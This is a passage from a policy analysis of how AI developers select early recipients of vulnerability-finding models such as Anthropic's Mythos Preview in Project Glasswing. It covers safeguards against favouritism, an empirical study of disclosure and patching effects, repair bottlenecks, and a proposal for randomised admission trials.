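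The other danger is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to weaponisation.

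Nobody has shown that either has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had, because the list and the criteria are unpublished. The same applied to Anthropic's unnamed recipients. But Anthropic cannot stop its competitors from serving an organisation it leaves out, while a government that controls several companies' lists can keep an organisation off all of them.

### Whether the rules favour incumbents

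Keeping the review framework secret favors the companies that have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the White House's preview had largely left out open-source developers. A large developer that attended the briefing can plan its next model and release schedule around the review, while a smaller one has to guess whether its model is covered. Semafor noted that companies that were not briefed could face a difficult choice about opting in.

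Excluding open-weight models from the government's review spares their makers a month's delay and much paperwork, which may help smaller companies catch up. However, some of these companies told Nolan or others in the industry that customers might prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The exclusion also means the review does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

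Recipients compete with each other too. A security company that gets a new model twelve weeks before its rivals can find flaws in its own products, which is the purpose of the scheme. It can also use the time to build better products and advertise access its competitors lack. A bank or a cloud provider might gain in the same way.

Large companies should still get early access. Their patches often protect the most people, and a developer that passed them over to help small firms would leave more of the public exposed. It makes more sense to limit the commercial advantage they gain. The terms of access could restrict the model to security work on existing products until the head start ends, and ban advertising based on early access. When two direct competitors both qualify, the developer should admit them in the same round. These limits would be hard to enforce fully, since companies will use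 what they learn from security work in new products, but they would remove the most obvious advantages.

### An outside body

An outside body could avoid both the developer's commercial interests and the government's wish for a useful weapon. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes turning Glasswing into an independent organisation for the whole industry, with its own board and funding. The essay draws on several precedents:

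| Body | What it does | What gave it force |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Oversees safety across American nuclear operators | After the Three Mile Island accident, every operator feared the backlash from another one |
| FINRA | Supervises American securities brokers | A government regulator oversees it |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Certifies that products are safe | Building codes, insurers and shops came to require its mark |
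| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrules the company on content decisions | Meta gave it binding legal authority |

The essay derives four conditions for successful self-regulation from such cases. The assessors must be independent experts, companies must lose something by staying out, enough companies must take part, and regulators, insurers or courts must give some weight to the self-regulatory body's judgements. In April, Glasswing did not fully meet any of these conditions. Anthropic ran it, OpenAI was not part of it, and it could not block anything.

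The precedents mostly concern whether a product or company is safe enough, which is easier to standardise than choosing between a hospital and a browser maker for early access. The bodies involved also took time to gain authority, and a head start lasts only months. According to the essay, American nuclear power became safer after the institute began its work but stagnated for decades, and a badly designed body could become a cartel in which competitors have to ask the established companies that run it for licences.

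There is less evidence for this option than for the other two because no independent body had chosen recipients for a major model by the time these arguments appeared. The closest working example is the Linux security teams' private mailing list, which is much smaller than an AI access programme would be and does not have to deal with political leaders such as presidents.

### Which safeguards a developer can adopt alone

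RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those who end up on the wrong side. Most of the usual answers need nobody's permission:

| Proposal | Main benefit | Main weakness | Can one developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can prepare, and critics can spot exceptions | Vague words such as "suitability" let anything through | Yes |
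| Written reasons | A rejected applicant learns what to fix | Full reasons could help an attacker reapply | Yes |
| Appeals | Someone corrects mistakes | Hostile applicants get a second chance | Yes |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Sales staff cannot steer the list | The company still wants to please large customers | Yes |
| Independent selection panel | Outsiders make or check the choices | The developer pays for it and could dissolve it | Yes, if it binds itself |
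| Rules shared across developers | Applicants face one standard | Developers could use it to shut out rivals | No |
| Statutory regulator | Courts and voters can hold someone to account | It takes years, and covers one country or bloc | No |

**Reasons and appeals.** A developer can give rejected applicants a general reason, such as "we could not verify who controls the company", without describing how it found out. Appeals need more care because they also give hostile applicants a second chance. With the invented error rates used earlier for screening, an assessor who sees 1,000 applicants rejects 98 honest ones and admits four of the 20 hostile ones. If everyone rejected appeals to a second, equally accurate assessor, about 88 more honest defenders get in, but the number of hostile recipients rises from four to about seven.

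The 88 extra defenders may well be worth the added risk. The developer can reduce that risk by asking for new evidence on appeal and starting successful appellants on a lower tier. Anthropic already lets rejected applicants reapply, but the same company may then judge the same application again. An appeal should go to somebody who did not make the first decision.

**Conflicts of interest.** Staff who sell the model should have no part in choosing its early recipients. The developer should also disclose how many recipients are its investors, resellers or largest customers, which it can do without naming them. Where several candidates score about equally, it could choose among them by lottery, since their scores give no good reason to prefer one over another and lobbying can't affect a random draw.

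A selection panel might include people who have run hospital networks, maintained open-source software or administered elections, with some members from outside the United States. Members would have to step aside when their employer or one of its competitors applied. The main practical difficulty is speed, because a panel that takes four weeks to choose recipients uses up a third of a twelve-week head start. The developer therefore needs to appoint the panel, and let it agree on the most important software suppliers, before the model is ready. In an emergency, the developer could admit recipients first and have the panel confirm or reverse each decision within two weeks.

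A developer can easily ignore a panel that can only advise. It could bind itself by contract to follow the panel's decisions, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. In the United States, a public promise also has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public by breaking their commitments. The Glasswing essay cites the online advertising industry, whose self-regulatory body has taken more than 120 compliance actions under this approach. Such promises still depend on a regulator willing to enforce them.

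Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone. RUSI argues that shared rules would make Washington's pressure easier to resist, though they would not remove it. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI run similar programmes, agreeing on minimum standards should be easier than it was in April. To avoid creating a cartel, the rules should cover how developers treat applicants, but not prices or release dates. Small developers should be able to join on the same terms.

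**A regulator** could make the decision. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers and evaluate their models on a published legal basis, which is a much better way to arrange government access than a classified threshold. Laws in California and New York also require developers to disclose information. Neither these laws nor the EU's provides a procedure for choosing early recipients.

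Just Security's April article proposes a power to pause a model's deployment, much as a bank regulator uses stress tests. The power would apply when the model crossed a limit set in advance, such as California's reporting threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions as long as the government disclosed them, courts could review them, and Congress could overrule them. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the security services. Anthropic also accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

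A power to pause a model's release covers whether and when it comes out, but not who gets it first. A regulator could hardly make that choice case by case. If 200,000 organisations applied and each application took one official a day, 100 officials would need about eight years. The law should instead have the regulator approve each developer's criteria, inspect a sample of decisions and hear appeals. The government could keep a right to object to a particular recipient on security grounds, but not to add recipients it favoured. It would have to give written reasons for any objection by a fixed deadline, and a court could examine those reasons, in private if necessary.

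Until such a law exists, a developer can publish how many recipients a government has asked it to add, remove or delay, unless a court or a statute forbids it. It can also treat a government's request for its own access like any other application. Neither step would have stopped the directive of 12 June, which forced Anthropic to switch off access for everyone. A developer that already has records of who its recipients are and where they work might be able to keep access on for some of them under the next directive. But the same records would make it easier for a government to shut out only foreigners, and an order that inconveniences fewer Americans will probably meet less resistance.

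## Checking whether early access helped

Whoever chooses the recipients needs to check afterwards whether those recipients removed more flaws than they would have without the model, and whether a different list of recipients would have protected more people. The best evidence on the first question comes from a study of Project Glasswing that Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, published in November 2026. There is hardly any evidence on the second, because nobody has published results for the hospitals, utilities and smaller firms that Anthropic or OpenAI turned down.

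### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

Mosk followed the eleven partners that Anthropic named at the launch, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The study counts disclosures, meaning flaws in each firm's products that became public, for every month from October 2025 to September 2026. Disclosures could have risen for reasons unrelated to Mythos Preview, so Mosk compared these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models throughout. The method subtracts the change at firms without access from the change at firms with it:

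log(1 + *N*) = *a* + *m* + *β* × *access* + error

*N* is a firm's disclosures in a month, *a* is that firm's usual level, and *m* is whatever affected all firms that month. *Access* is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. The estimate of *β*, the extra growth at firms with access, was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The average recipient had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more per firm a month.

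The result depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Rise in disclosures at firms with access |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 119% |
| Chinese firms, giving more weight to firms with many flaws | 211% |
| Chinese firms, estimating the effect of Opus 4.6 separately | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −3%, no clear effect |

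The last row is reassuring because finding an effect where there was no launch would have meant the method was unreliable. Adding the sample's nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, left the main estimate unchanged, but those firms disclosed only ten flaws in total.

The 63% matters because Chinese firms couldn't use Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February, so part of the 120% reflects the general ban. However, 63% is probably too low, because the calculation counts March under Opus 4.6 even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

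The comparison with large firms outside China looks much weaker, and is only borderline significant by the usual statistical test. Much of the difference is probably due to timing. This comparison has to end in May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June, and even against the Chinese firms the effect was only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and grew later. Some of the 26 might also have been among the roughly 40 unnamed organisations that received access in April, which would hide part of the effect.

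### What recipients found, and what outsiders did

Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with above-median potential damage, rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month, so the increase was not mainly in trivial flaws. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use remotely without an account roughly doubled. Publicly credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32, the most direct sign that the model produced new discoveries.

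Mosk also found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. One test used flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. Firms with access took no longer than before to fix them, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. In the other test, Linux distributions, which package software for users, passed on fixes as quickly as before. But both tests cover only flaws that became public, so they leave out any still stuck in a queue inside a company.

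Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who earn money by reporting flaws in other people's software and did not have the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the recipients' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it. They had not left the field, since they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other firms' code outside China. This shift may benefit firms without access, but only slightly, because even the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on recipients' code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the decline in reports on recipients' code may have begun before the launch.

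Recipients still got about three times as many outside reports as before, because many new researchers began sending them. The 57% therefore applies to established researchers, not to the total number of reports.

### Why a falling share of exploited flaws proves little

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of recipients' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. If early access caused the drop, it reduced exploitation in that first month by about two-thirds.

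But the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because a firm discloses more flaws. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If it discloses 2,200 with the new model and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.6%. Mosk found roughly this pattern. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, recipients together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

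The way people discover flaws also lowers the share that have been exploited. Defenders often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, so it counts as exploited from the start. A model that reads code mostly finds flaws nobody has used yet. A firm that searches its code more will therefore have a lower share of exploited flaws, even if it has not stopped any attacks.

The unchanged number of zero-days in recipients' products is still mildly good news. Each disclosure gives attackers information, and public exploit code for recipients' flaws rose by about two-thirds, roughly in step with disclosures, but attacks did not visibly increase. However, if defenders were finding the flaws that matter before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, and so far it hasn't. It may be too early to tell, since recipients have only about four a month in total and attackers had probably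 developed most of these before April. The counts are enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

A figure from a critic of Glasswing is ambiguous in the same way. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be rare if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

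Mosk's study has three larger limits. First, Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers, which have correspondingly large security teams, rather than selecting recipients at random, so the results are little evidence of what a water utility would do with the model. Second, disclosure rules differ between countries. China gives firms two days to report flaws to the state and restricts what they may share abroad. A sudden clampdown is an unlikely explanation for the results, because those rules date from 2021 and Chinese disclosures rose after the launch, but any flaws that the authorities kept secret would be missing from public data. Third, the study cannot show whether anyone installed the patches.

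### From candidates to installed patches

Anthropic and its partners have published much larger numbers than Mosk, but many of them count something earlier in the process. The clearest are on a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its own search of open-source software. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A model reported a possible flaw |
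| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm checked it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The reviewer judged it real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Maintainers received a report, in 3,225 cases without outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers released a fix |
| Installed | Unknown | Users are running the fixed version |

Of the candidate flaws reviewed, 94.2% were confirmed, which Anthropic calls the true positive rate. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all 37,966 candidates, because reviewers have seen only 17% of them and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious. The confirmed flaws also include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix.

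Maintainers can be much harder to convince than reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. The rest awaited a verdict, according to VulnCheck. Curl is only one project and has been examined unusually well, so other maintainers may find more real vulnerabilities in the reports they receive.

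The models also overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A developer that counts "critical flaws found" should therefore use the maintainers' ratings.

Sources disagree even about the number of patches. VulnCheck reports only 217 fixes, 15 of them new between early September and early November, and concludes that repairs have almost stopped. Its figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings separate from the dashboard. The dashboard's total of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic's report, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*. That total rose from 421 over the same two months, so repairs were slow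 but had not stopped. The two official counts still differ by a factor of three, which is a good reason for an outside audit.

Partners' figures, such as the more than 10,000 serious flaws reported in Glasswing's first weeks, are harder to check. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Neither total measures how many flaws the partners had fixed.

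Mozilla's result is more useful because the same organisation found the flaws, judged them and shipped the repairs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview and rated 180 of them as high severity. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier two-week search, 14 of them high severity. The better model probably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla had also built a system around it to generate tests, remove duplicates and track repairs. Nobody has published a test that separates the model's effect from the system's.

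Microsoft, another partner, patched a record 1,413 flaws in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). The total does not show how many of them Mythos Preview found.

There is no public count of how many organisations have installed these particular patches, and the evidence on patching in general is discouraging. The ratings firm Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Attackers are faster. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of the time, exploitation starts within a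 week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers ignore most flaws, so a late patch is usually harmless, but an organisation rarely knows in advance which flaws they will exploit.

### Where repairs get stuck

Many people now argue that flaws have become easy to find and that the bottleneck is fixing them. The dashboard supports this for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. By 2 November, the figures were 5,087 and 629. Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released about 23 patches a week. The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the same pace, clearing them would take nearly four years,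 though many will be duplicates or not worth fixing.

There is also an earlier bottleneck, at the review stage. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports to maintainers followed an outside review. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may have been waiting to be reported, minus duplicates and any that Anthropic had already reported directly. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows to be real. Delay has already wasted some of this work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had presumably found them first, as an attacker could just as easily have done.

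Pesoli and colleagues explain the economics with a simple formula. The cost of each accepted fix is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*n* × *p*)

where *G* is the cost of generating *n* candidates, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing patches and tests, and *T* of the maintainers' own review and release work. The share of candidates that are real is *p*. Suppose that 100 candidates cost $10,000 to generate and $20,000 to check, and that half are real. Preparing each fix costs $600 and the maintainers' work another $800. Each accepted fix then costs $2,000. If a new model makes generation ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $1,820. If it also produces worse candidates, so that only a quarter are real, the cost rises to $2,240. The figures are invented, but they show how a cheaper search can make repairs more expensive.

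Anthropic has responded partly by moving the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, and by then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, according to Poireault. Some projects can cope with unchecked reports, but checking them uses up the time of the people who write the fixes. On 26 October curl began to accept less serious reports only as public issues, because it was receiving so many from all sources.

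Mosk's finding that vendors fixed flaws as quickly as before seems to contradict this. The most likely explanation is that large companies can pay people to repair their own code, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned. Large firms may also have backlogs of flaws that outsiders can't see. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that the larger group of partners reported after about a month.

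This makes closed programmes hard to judge. Cornelißen points out that the public can follow Anthropic's open-source findings but not what Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding details of unpatched flaws, because those details would help attackers.

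Anthropic's ledger partly solves the problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details without revealing them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they have not been changed. A developer could require recipients to do the same for flaws in their own products. An independent auditor would still need to inspect a sample, because a hash does not prove that a flaw is real or that anyone fixed it.

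### What a developer should record

A developer that wants to judge its own choices must start collecting data before recipients log in, because it can't reconstruct later how exposed they were at the start. Mosk could work from public records because software makers publish their flaws, but a hospital doesn't publish a record when it closes an open connection or changes a password.

| Record | How to measure it | How a simple count misleads |
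|---|---|---|
| Fixes installed | Share of affected machines running the fixed version after 30 and 90 days | A published patch protects nobody until somebody installs it |
| Time to fix | Dates of discovery, confirmation, report, patch and installation | Averages leave out flaws that are still open |
| Benefit to non-recipients | Outside users who installed recipients' patches, and flaws reported in shared software | A recipient can fix its own copy and tell nobody |
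| Misuse | Confirmed incidents, suspended accounts, and flaws that recipients found but never reported | No incidents may mean that nobody looked |
| Results for rejected applicants | The same measures, from outside scans or by agreement | Recipients may have been better defended from the start |

Time to fix is especially easy to get wrong because an average of completed patches leaves out the flaws that are still open. In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. Suppose 20 of 100 flaws are patched after two weeks and the other 80 are still open after 24 weeks. The average for completed patches is two weeks, but the typical flaw has been open for at least 24 weeks. The developer should report what share of *all* flaws had a patch after 30, 90 and 180 days.

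The age of open flaws is misleading in the opposite direction, because it can make a firm look slower than it is. The security firm Detectify found that 86% to 97% of open critical and high flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Flaws that are fixed quickly drop out of this count, so the share of old ones can be high even at a firm that fixes most flaws within days.

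Finding no misuse among the recipients inspected also does not rule it out in the rest of the programme. If a developer thoroughly inspects 200 recipients and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or around 75 hostile recipients in a programme of 5,000.

Rejected applicants are the hardest group to follow, because they have no obligation to the developer. The developer could offer them a free check of their internet-facing systems, or credits for a public model, in return for permission to measure their progress. If it scores applicants, it can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be much alike. Comparing all recipients with all rejected applicants would be unfair, because the developer chose recipients partly for their ability. If applicants just below the cut-off improve as fast as those just above it, early access probably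 did little good for recipients near the cut-off.

### Admitting some recipients in random order

A developer could learn much more by admitting some organisations in random order. Suppose 150 similar water utilities qualify, about as many organisations as Anthropic added in June, and the developer can train and support only 75 at a time. It draws lots to decide which 75 start now and which start eight weeks later. Just before the second group starts, an outside assessor compares how many serious weaknesses each group has fixed.

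Because the groups were assigned at random, they should differ only by luck in size, budget and skill. Anything that affects both, such as a better public model or a new wave of attacks, cancels out when they are compared. The second group can keep using tools already on sale, so the test measures the added benefit of *early* access, which has to justify making everyone else wait. No utility permanently loses its place, and half would have had to wait anyway.

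The developer can limit the test to applicants it cannot rank reliably and draw lots among them. A browser maker should still go first.

Companies already run such experiments with AI tools. Mosk cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, in which access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Unlike delaying a coding assistant, delaying access in a security trial could put essential services such as the water supply at risk, so the trial would need a rule for ending the wait early, for instance if attackers began to target the second group.

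The main measure should be installed fixes and corrected settings, with attacks recorded as a supplement, because measuring fixes requires far fewer utilities. If the share of weaknesses fixed typically varies by 25 percentage points between utilities, a trial with 75 in each group would reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of utilities that suffer a serious attack, the developer would need about 2,300 in each group, which is impractical.

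The comparison would understate the benefit of access because some of that benefit would spill over to the second group. For example, if a utility in the first group reports a flaw in a common pump controller and the manufacturer fixes it, the second group gets the same patch. The developer can reduce this problem by drawing lots for whole clusters of utilities that share a supplier, though it then needs more utilities in total. It should count repairs that depend on local work, such as closing remote logins, separately from suppliers' patches. Utilities in the second group might also postpone repairs because they expect help soon, which would make the comparison overstate the benefit.

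A developer that will not admit applicants by lottery can still stagger admissions and record the dates, but it has to choose the order carefully. If it admits the best-prepared applicants first, they will probably fix more flaws than those admitted later, whether or not the model helps. Admitting applicants in the order they applied is only slightly better, since well-staffed organisations tend to apply sooner. A start date that depends on when an engineer happens to be free is closer to random.

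The developer should choose the main measure before the trial starts and let someone independent analyse the results. It could publish a hash of the admission order in advance, as Anthropic does for flaws, so that nobody could later move a disappointing recipient from one group to the other. The same trial could test the value of hands-on help if the developer sent engineers to a random half of each group once it had access.
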